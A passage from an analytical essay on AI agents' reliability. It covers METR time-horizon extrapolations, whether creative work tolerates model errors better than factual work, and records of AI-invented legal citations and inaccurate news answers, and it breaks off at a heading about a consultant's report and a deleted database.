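2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate p is

T × ln(p) / ln(0.5),

which makes the 99% horizon 1/69 of the 50% horizon and the 99.9% horizon 1/693 of it. The table applies the formula to METR's 27 hours. The last column assumes that every horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it would if the failure rate per minute kept halving.

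| Success rate | Longest task now | Months until that success rate extends to 27-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 |
| 98% | 47 minutes | 18 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement or a forecast. On these assumptions, models would complete 27-hour software tasks 99% of the time by about September 2028 and 99.9% of the time a year later. If the doubling time returned to seven months, reaching those success rates would take about 43 and 66 months, so models could reach 99% by about 2030 but not 99.9%.

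The 98% row applies to the employer in the earlier example of a $1,000 error and a $20 saving. Work worth $20 seldom takes a skilled person more than 47 minutes, so the best models would already be good enough to use unchecked if the employer's tasks were as tidy as METR's and the half-life model were accurate, but both conditions are doubtful.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon to test the model against. Measuring one would take hundreds of nearly faultless tasks, which METR doesn't have. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends have been very similar.

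### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Ord had good reason to choose the simplest curve, because it has one adjustable number where METR's has two and it fitted the 2025 data about equally well. The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used, METR's figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

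The prediction was less accurate for a later model, GPT-5. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 25 minutes at 80% success and two hours and 17 minutes at 50%, so the 80% horizon was only 18% as long as the 50% horizon. In METR's curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. With GPT-5's ratio and a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a curve of this kind gives horizons of about six minutes at 99% and 20 seconds at 99.9%. The wait for 27-hour tasks lengthens to about 29 months at 99% and 44 months at 99.9%. Two curves that are both reasonable near 50% therefore give horizons that differ by a factor of four at 99% and seven at 99.9%.

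One likely reason for the low ratio is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with the same chance of failing in every minute of every task would have had mixed results on most of these tasks.

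Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern on longer tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. An employer whose work resembled those four tasks could get far more from the model than its average horizon suggests. But identifying such work takes many trials. METR runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds all six times could still fail almost 40% of the time.

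The half-life model may also be wrong about short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for the models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. A model's success rate should therefore be almost the same at 2.3 minutes as at 23 minutes, whereas under the half-life model its failure rate would be ten times lower. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, cutting a 20-minute task into two-minute pieces would make a model little more likely to succeed at any one piece than at the whole task. Improvement could also come in a jump, because a model that became good enough for two-minute tasks would soon be good enough for 30-minute ones. They found that going from a 30-minute to a five-hour horizon takes much more progress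 than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, one critic argues that even the 80% horizon is far too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty from the length at which it completes 80% of a random selection of tasks. Suppose that a third of one-hour tasks are easy for a model, which completes them 95% of the time, a third are typical, at 80%, and a third are hard, at 35%. The model would complete only 70% of one-hour tasks overall, despite its 80% chance on a typical one. To reach 80% overall, the employer would have to give it shorter tasks.

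An employer who can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones needs the answer to the second question. By the post's estimate, METR's published 80% time horizons were roughly ten times too long.

People who work with METR disputed this in the comments. They said METR fits its curve to results from all tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so the published figure is already close to the average that an employer needs. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post's method gave 110 minutes for typical tasks and five minutes for random ones. A statistician who does some work for METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The post's author admitted describing METR's method incorrectly, but didn't accept that it gives the average either, and thought there was too little data to settle the question.

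The tenfold overstatement is therefore possible but far from established. Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The statistician recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimate is too long for an easy task or too short for a hard one, tasks of equal length will seem to vary more in difficulty than they do.

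These problems affect the estimated pace of improvement much less than they affect the horizons. A reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long. A 10% change would shift the 22 months in the illustration by about two months either way.

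The steady doubling time seen so far may not continue. The LessWrong post fitted four growth curves to METR's data, including one that accelerates and one that levels off, and all four fit equally well. Under the steady curve, models reach a 50% horizon of one month of human work in September 2028. Under the accelerating curve they reach it in November 2027, and under the curve that levels off they almost never do.

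### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

The best test of these extrapolations is how agents do on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Naam compared the extrapolations with two AI companies' own figures. He used OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's research, and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

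Naam's most striking comparison uses an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. His central estimates for internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the 26.7-hour horizon was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

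Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks; METR didn't measure it. METR's 80% horizon reached three hours in April, and doubling every 3.6 months would have taken it to about seven hours by September. That is about 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, compared with 133 times using the 26.7-hour figure. Naam's comparisons for the companies' own models give similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The gap is still too large for the dispute about METR's statistics alone to explain.

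OpenAI's agents did better on long tasks than a 12-minute horizon might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. Under the half-life model, agents with that record should have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes rather than 12. They must therefore fail more short tasks than the model predicts, which suggests that many of their failures have little to do with task length.

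The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen, they handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks concerning inference (running a trained model). Naam addresses the objection that some tasks may also have been impossible. Somebody has usually solved a benchmark task before a model attempts it, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist. If more than one request in five were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length.

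Critics also suggested to Naam that Anthropic's models might be far ahead of the OpenAI and Google models he examined. He had little comparable data from Anthropic and called on the company to publish more. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index. None of the six, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

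The 12-minute horizon for research at an AI company means that an employer can't divide METR's horizon by 69 and expect 99% success on the firm's own work. A model might still be trusted with 12 minutes of bookkeeping, because entering invoices is easier and better defined than that research.

### People fail at long tasks too

Holding models to a fixed success rate can make them look worse than the people they would replace, because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. They completed more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, compared with the roughly 6% they would have completed if their risk of failing per minute had been constant, as Ord assumes for agents.

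People's success fell more slowly than agents', perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes. But Ord points out that mixing people of different ability produces the same pattern. Weaker participants fail early in a long task, so results on the longest tasks mostly reflect the strongest participants.

Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 73% of 12-hour tasks, over three times the human figure. The comparison is rough because the agent's horizon comes from a newer set of tasks. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled human participants on coding and optimization tasks. Those participants didn't come close to meeting a 99% success standard on long tasks of this kind.

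The participants were also at a disadvantage compared with established employees. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they were new to each project and were told to work as fast as they could. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. In accounting, an agent has to compete with someone who has handled the same client for years and should do much better than a newcomer.

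How METR handles failed human attempts also affects the horizons. It normally bases a task's length on successful attempts alone, so a task that defeats most people can appear short if a few experts finish it quickly. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%, which would raise a 27-hour horizon to 35 to 40 hours.

Checking an agent's work along the way, as employers usually do with a new contractor, can stop its errors from compounding. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes 81% of eight-hour tasks. Suppose someone checks its work every hour, catches nine in ten failures and has the agent redo any hour in which they find one. The task success rate rises to about 98%, and the agent does only about 2% more work. But the employer has to pay for eight checks, and a person has to be able to judge each hour's work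 before the rest is finished.

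## Does creative work tolerate errors better than factual work?

Checking an agent every hour helps only if the checker can tell good work from bad. This seems easy for a slogan or a poem, which is one reason many people think language models suit creative work better than factual work. Creative work here means work that people judge by whether they like it or whether it serves its purpose, rather than by whether it is correct.

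People usually argue that creative work tolerates errors better because it has more acceptable answers. Thousands of slogans could sell a running shoe, while an invoice has only one correct total. The person who asked for the slogan can also see right away whether it is good and discard a bad one in a few seconds.

If all this holds, creative users can rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model writes a usable slogan in one attempt out of five. A copywriter who asks for 20 slogans has a 99% chance of getting at least one usable one, if the attempts are independent. A bookkeeper whose model finds the right total in one attempt out of five can also ask 20 times, but can't tell which total is right without adding up the invoice.

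### What happened when consultants used GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a direct comparison. In 2023, some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the study worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. This involved 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Human graders scored each answer from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the instructions averaged 5.9. The average gain with AI was 32%. The often-quoted 40% comes from an earlier version of Dell'Acqua and colleagues' work. Consultants with AI also completed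 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

The other half had to recommend the company brand with the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. Without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the instructions. Together, the two AI groups did 19 percentage points worse than the group without AI.

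The researchers had selected creative tasks that GPT-4 would do well and a factual task that it would do badly, so its apparent benefit to creative work and harm to factual work may not extend to other tasks. They tested the shoe tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 gave useful output from simple prompts, and they designed the brand problem to be hard for it. The spreadsheet in the brand problem looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and a model given all the material tended to reach the wrong conclusion. If the researchers had chosen a calculation that GPT-4 did well and a story that it did badly, the same design could have given the opposite result.

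The creative-factual explanation also fits other details poorly. The shoe tasks included analytical questions, and AI raised the scores on those too. The two halves of the experiment also used different scoring, so a weak paragraph might lower a press release from 7 to 6, while a wrong brand counted as a complete failure. The halves would have been easier to compare if the graders had marked each press release as fit or unfit to send out.

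The brand problem is more useful as evidence about noticing errors. Recommendations written with GPT-4 were right less often than those written without AI, but they scored higher for coherence (6.9, or 7.3 with the instructions, against 5.9). The consultants were specialists doing familiar work, and those with AI finished in 26 to 31 minutes on average, compared with 38 for those without it. Those with AI apparently accepted a well-written answer without reading the interviews closely enough to see its errors.

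GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. Even with models from that period, studies of other kinds of work had mixed results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe studies in which AI helped weaker law students a great deal in exams but made stronger ones do worse, while among small-business owners in Kenya it was the stronger ones who gained.

More recent evidence from medicine shows AI reducing errors in factual work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians at Penda, a Kenyan chain of clinics, with and without AI Consult, a tool that reviews their decisions and warns of possible mistakes. Those with the tool made fewer errors in taking histories, ordering tests, diagnosing and treating. The tool prevented roughly one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The study differs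 from the consulting experiment because the clinicians made the decisions themselves and the model looked for mistakes. A false warning took a little of their time, whereas a consultant who trusted GPT-4's choice of brand failed the task.

### How people react to errors they can see

Tolerance can also mean that people keep wanting to use a tool after seeing it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams like those in slide presentations. Each participant watched ten attempts and saw one, three or five fail. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

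The participants then bid for the chance to have the tool draw new diagrams from prompts they wrote. Each success earned them 50 cents. A computer picked a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Errors seen | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
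|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the chance of winning by the 50-cent prize, so a 90% chance is worth 45 cents. People bid less than that value at every error rate, and the gap was by far the largest when the tool was fairly reliable. Raising the failures from one in ten to five in ten lowered the average bid by only about a fifth, although it lowered the value of the chance by 44%. Some people may have doubted their own prompts more than the tool, which would explain low bids even after nine successes.

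People bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected the failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at something easy is hard to predict.

The experiment had no factual task for comparison, so it can't show whether people are more forgiving of errors in creative work. Its task was also closer to factual work than it looks, because a diagram either matches the sketch or doesn't. The experiment does suggest that people's willingness to use a tool is a poor guide to whether its error rate is acceptable. Participants saw every failure and still adjusted their bids only a little, and people who don't notice the errors have even less reason to adjust.

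### Four tasks under the break-even rule

The break-even rule from the first section gives a way to test the line between creative and factual work. Let a correct output save v, a missed error cost L, and a check cost c and catch a share d of the errors. A model is then worth using with the check if its success rate is above

(c + (1 − d)L) / (v + (1 − d)L).

Creativity isn't in the formula, so it could matter only by changing one of the four quantities. The table applies the rule to two creative tasks and two factual ones, using invented but plausible amounts.

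| Task | Correct output saves | Missed error costs | Success rate needed without a check | Check | Success rate needed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | $20 | $1,000 | 98% | 5 cents, catches every bad one | 0.25% |
| Restaurant suggestion | $5 | $10 | 67% | 30 cents, catches 95% | 15% |
| Chapter of a novel | $500 | $2,000 | 80% | $50, catches 80% | 50% |
| Drug dose | $5 | $100,000 | 99.995% | $1, catches 99% | 99.6% |

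Creative work tolerates errors better than factual work almost entirely because it is quick to check. A company that printed slogans without reading them would need a model that is right 98% of the time, the same as in the earlier example of a $1,000 factual error. If someone reads each slogan first, which takes about five seconds, one usable slogan in 400 is enough.

That tolerance disappears for faults that people can't find by reading. Suppose one in 100 slogans that people like uses a phrase another company already owns, and the resulting trademark dispute costs $50,000. The average loss is then $500 per slogan, 25 times what the slogan saves. A lawyer can search for trademarks, but this costs far more than five cents.

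A restaurant suggestion is partly a matter of taste, but whether the place exists and opens on Mondays is a fact. Errors about these facts are still tolerable, because a wasted trip is a small loss and the opening hours are easy to look up. Which oil the kitchen uses is just as factual, but the answer must be far more reliable if the person asking has a severe peanut allergy, because a mistake could kill them.

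The error in the novel is a break in continuity, such as a character who dies in chapter 3 and reappears in chapter 20. A copy editor can catch it only by remembering the earlier chapter, and will miss some of these contradictions. If each of 40 chapters has a 2% chance of containing one that the editor misses, 55% of such novels will go to print with at least one. Given the amounts in the table, the novel needs a more reliable model than the restaurant suggestion does, even though it is the more creative task. That order might be reversed for a publisher that sells only e-books and can correct them in an hour.

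For the drug dose, checking raises the tolerable error rate from one in 20,000 to one in 250. Software that compares each dose with the maximum for the patient's weight could catch most gross overdoses. It would be much worse at catching a dose that is normal for most people but wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. If the model makes errors of that kind, the 99% in the table is far too high.

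The belief that creative work tolerates errors probably comes largely from the examples people have in mind. They compare birthday poems and slogans with medicine, law and accounts, so the creative tasks happen to be easy to judge, and mistakes in them do little harm. Comparing restaurant suggestions with a film script that costs $100 million to produce would give the opposite impression.

### Who can tell whether writing is good?

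Users may not be able to see at once whether a longer piece of writing is good. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 comparisons of excerpts by human writers and by AI. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers had a six- to eightfold preference for the human excerpts, while the general readers chose the AI excerpts for quality 50–62% of the time, depending on the model.

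The trained readers also agreed with one another far more about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general readers' low agreement supports the claim that creative work has many acceptable outputs, since it is hard to call a passage a failure if ordinary readers can't agree that it is one. But the trained readers evidently noticed faults that most people miss. An amateur who likes a chapter written by a model may therefore have overlooked its faults, just as a manager might accept a wrong sales figure, and may learn of them only when an editor rejects the book.

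Whether a model's creative draft succeeds depends partly on who reads it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which average readers preferred AI texts even to those of top writers such as Shakespeare, and others in which literary experts preferred the work of professional writers to AI texts.

Further training of a model can change whether experts prefer its writing to human writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models imitated the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only a prompt, expert judges who didn't know which text was which preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the models were trained further on an author's complete works, the judges preferred the AI version 62% of the time. This is strong evidence that models can learn qualities that experts value.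 It is weaker evidence about original writing, because a famous author's complete works give the model a clear target, and no such target exists for a new writer's style.

Sameness is a fault in fiction, but even an expert can't detect it in a single text. Suppose a model gives the same twist to 30% of the people who ask it for a ghost story. Each of them may be delighted with it. But if one of them enters the story in a competition against ten other writers who used the same model, there is a 97% chance that at least one other entry has the same twist. In factual work, users want a model to give the same answer every time, provided the answer is right, so training that makes a model more dependable for accountants could make it less useful to novelists. Switching to another company's model may not help much if different models tend to produce the same plots, as they do the same wrong answers.

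Book buyers tolerate AI writing to some extent. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports that AI wrote more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books as of 2026, and that these books bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. If both figures cover the same market, these books earn on average less than half as much as other books. Lower quality could explain this, but so could lower prices or the number of titles one person can now publish.

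### Could factual work become the more reliable of the two?

Some evidence suggests that models might improve fastest at the exact, technical work that sceptics consider unsuitable for them. Reinforcement learning depends on grading a model's attempts. Software can grade a sum in moments, but grading a novel takes longer because readers have to judge it, and they may disagree.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress also hadn't sped up on WeirdML V2, another programming test. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on the test's format, in which models get no outside tools, but there is too little data to be sure. If so, models improve quickly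 at a task when it is easy to check and developers train for it.

Queen and Zou's study points the same way, since most of the weaknesses that persisted concerned preferences and judgment.

METR tested models' judgment directly in its November 2026 update. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems, scored the designs, and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR concluded that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

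Designing a test is like creative work in that many different outputs are acceptable, but the task still wasn't easy, and checking the output wasn't cheap. If an expert who earns $100 an hour needs half an hour to read a design, each one costs $50 to judge. If a useful design saves $1,000 of staff time, more than 5% of the model's attempts have to be useful to justify the cost of reading them. This expert would need ten hours to read 20 bad test designs, while a copywriter can skim 20 bad slogans in under two minutes.

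The designs had still improved. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Meeting a minimum standard evidently wasn't enough to make METR's researchers want to use a design. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on LessWrong, explains how such progress can go unnoticed. If a researcher needs ideas that rate at least 7 out of 10, a model that improves from 2 to 6 will seem to have made no progress, because the researcher still rejects everything it produces. Another small improvement could make many of its ideas usable at once.

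METR's results are a weak basis for predicting when that will happen. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that they included only a few judgment tasks. He quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Todd thinks the argument for a reversal confuses being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that both models and experts rate. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also argues that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. But he accepts that models may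 be improving more slowly than average at creative writing, conceptual reasoning and choosing good research questions.

The LMCA trend is good evidence against the idea that judgment has stopped improving. However, the test uses experts' ratings as an answer key, so it measures whether a model can recognize a good argument, which is easier to grade than whether it can produce one. Creative writing has no such answer key. Todd relies instead on readers' votes between models, which show steady improvement except for a decline with Claude Opus 4.8 that many users complained about. These votes can show which model's stories are more popular, but not how often a story is good enough to publish.

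Some creative tasks can be made easier to check. A company can run two slogans as online advertisements and count the clicks, which gives developers data to train on within a day. TasteVal, another of Todd's examples, similarly scores research "taste" by having models design experiments and measuring how much computing they need to reach a given result. Novels are much harder to test this way because a book may take years to find its readers.

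Many factual tasks are also hard to check. A program can instantly recompute an invoice total, but someone grading an answer about the number of elevator operators in 1980 first has to find the census table. A wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months, or forever. Even when developers have the right answer, training a model on one arbitrary fact teaches it nothing about the next one. But the habit of looking facts up, and of declining to answer when the search fails, can carry over to other questions.

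Progress within factual work is therefore likely to be uneven. Models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's advanced problems. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which requires models to produce legal documents, Todd reports that GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as ease of grading, so the contrast is only an illustration. Accounting also includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. Software can detect within a second that a ledger doesn't balance, and developers can generate millions of ledgers for a model to practice on. But whether a dinner was a business expense depends on who was there, so someone has to ask about it to check the model's answer.

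## What errors have cost in deployed factual work

Lawyers, journalists, consultants and programmers already use language models for factual work. If errors made the models unfit for it, court decisions, audits and accident reports should contain signs of harm. These records do include serious failures, but they rarely include the number of tasks that went well, so we can't calculate an error rate from most of them.

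### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone with a legal database could have found that these decisions didn't exist. When the court and their opponents questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

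Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which the use of AI remained unproven. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). That count omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

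Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. The 1,598 US cases that the press reported in June must have been the world total, which freeCodeCamp puts at 1,633 later that month. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases led to professional discipline. Where the database gave an amount of money, the median was $3,000.

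The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. It reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he attributes 64% of the cases to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. People without a lawyer seldom have access to a commercial legal database, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

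### The most expensive briefs

The database's largest US penalty involving a lawyer came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which a woman sued her two brothers for control of an Oregon winery and $12 million. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that her side filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the brothers' lawyers pointed these out, her lead lawyer deleted the false cases and refiled the argument, which still misstated the law. The judge called this an attempted cover-up.

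In December 2025 the judge struck out the briefs and dismissed the woman's claims for good. He also fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using a formula from an earlier Oregon case (NWSidebar, *Parade of Horribles*, 2026). The amount matches $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The brothers' costs and legal fees came to another $94,704 (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026), and a local lawyer who had taken little part in the case had to pay 15% of that.

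The total of about $110,000 is more than an honest mistake would have cost, because the judge was also punishing the lawyers' lack of candor. Another Oregon firm promptly admitted filing two invented citations, and the court found the firm's own remedies sufficient. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. It fined the lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming.

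Checking the winery briefs would have cost far less than the penalty. If looking up a citation takes ten minutes, someone could have exposed all 23 fabrications in under four hours. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the nonprofit Free Law Project describes a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. Finding invented cases therefore takes less effort than doing the work, contrary to sceptics who say that finding a model's errors takes just as much.

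They have a stronger point about subtler errors. A lookup tool can't check whether a real case supports the claim a lawyer attaches to it, and most of the false quotations in *Fletcher* were attributed to real cases. Hicks also cites tests in which briefs written by the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's strong arguments. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these mistakes.

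### What the number of cases can show

Recorded US cases involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The count also depends on how many filings people write with AI and how many of the errors they catch, so the rise doesn't prove that models got worse. If people wrote four times as many filings with AI, courts caught twice as large a share of the invented citations, and models invented half as many per filing, the number of recorded cases would still quadruple.

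AI use has grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection of errors has probably improved too, since judges now know what to look for and Charlotin finds their decisions through referrals and automated searches.

The worldwide quarterly count has recently started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better models and tools. But part of the drop may disappear as he finds more decisions. Although the database had about 700 cases in January, October figures in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) imply 939 from before 2026, so he added about a quarter of them after the January count. The third quarter would need 23% more cases to match the first.

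Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, controlled for use and detection by giving the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. They checked every case citation the models produced, more than 8,000 in total. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and lesser-known ones, which are harder to check. A model that cites 20 cases per document and invents 1.5% of them makes as many errors per document, on average, as one that cites five and invents 6%.

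The newest model in that test is about a year old, and Queen and Zou found that later models rarely invented references to academic work. It would be reasonable to expect a similar improvement in law, but the test didn't include those later models.

People also make citation errors. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park analyzed millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that about 6% of citations were defective. The share was similar before ChatGPT, and they detected no jump afterward. GPT-5.1's error rate helps explain why a jump would be hard to see. If a model with that error rate had written a tenth of all citations, with no other errors and nobody checking them, the defective share would have risen from 6% to less than 6.1%.

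Errors made at the same rate can do different amounts of harm, depending on their kind. When a lawyer mistypes a page number, the reader can usually still find a real decision. An invented case supports nothing, and the opposing lawyers, clerks and judge have to spend time looking for it. The $3,000 median includes the opposing lawyers' time only where a court awarded them fees.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million court cases since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This rate is a minimum, because most of those lawsuits probably involved little AI and many errors went unnoticed. Even so, such a low rate makes it hard to argue that invented citations have made AI unusable in legal work. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things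 considered".

### Answers about the news

News is a harder test in one respect, because the right answer can change from day to day. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion and other qualities (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

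Journalists in the EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers about news, and The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% had some kind of problem. The 45% includes answers with faults other than false statements. Significant sourcing problems, such as crediting a broadcaster with a claim it hadn't made, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 20% had major accuracy problems. In one example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death.

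Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, and this raised the average for the four assistants considerably. The other three averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for audiences. But a fifth of answers had major accuracy problems, which is far too many for a newsroom that wants to publish without checking, and the EBU and BBC concluded that assistants were "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". The models date from mid-2025, so the figures can't show how current models would do. The EBU was still citing the same figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

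Smaller tests from 2026 had mixed results. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did. That comparison is useful because someone who gives up a chatbot will probably go back to a search engine. But Full Fact's tests the same month found several chatbots repeating false claims. Jordaan (2026) adds in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend support to a conspiracy theory by leaving out context.

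### A consultant's report and a deleted database

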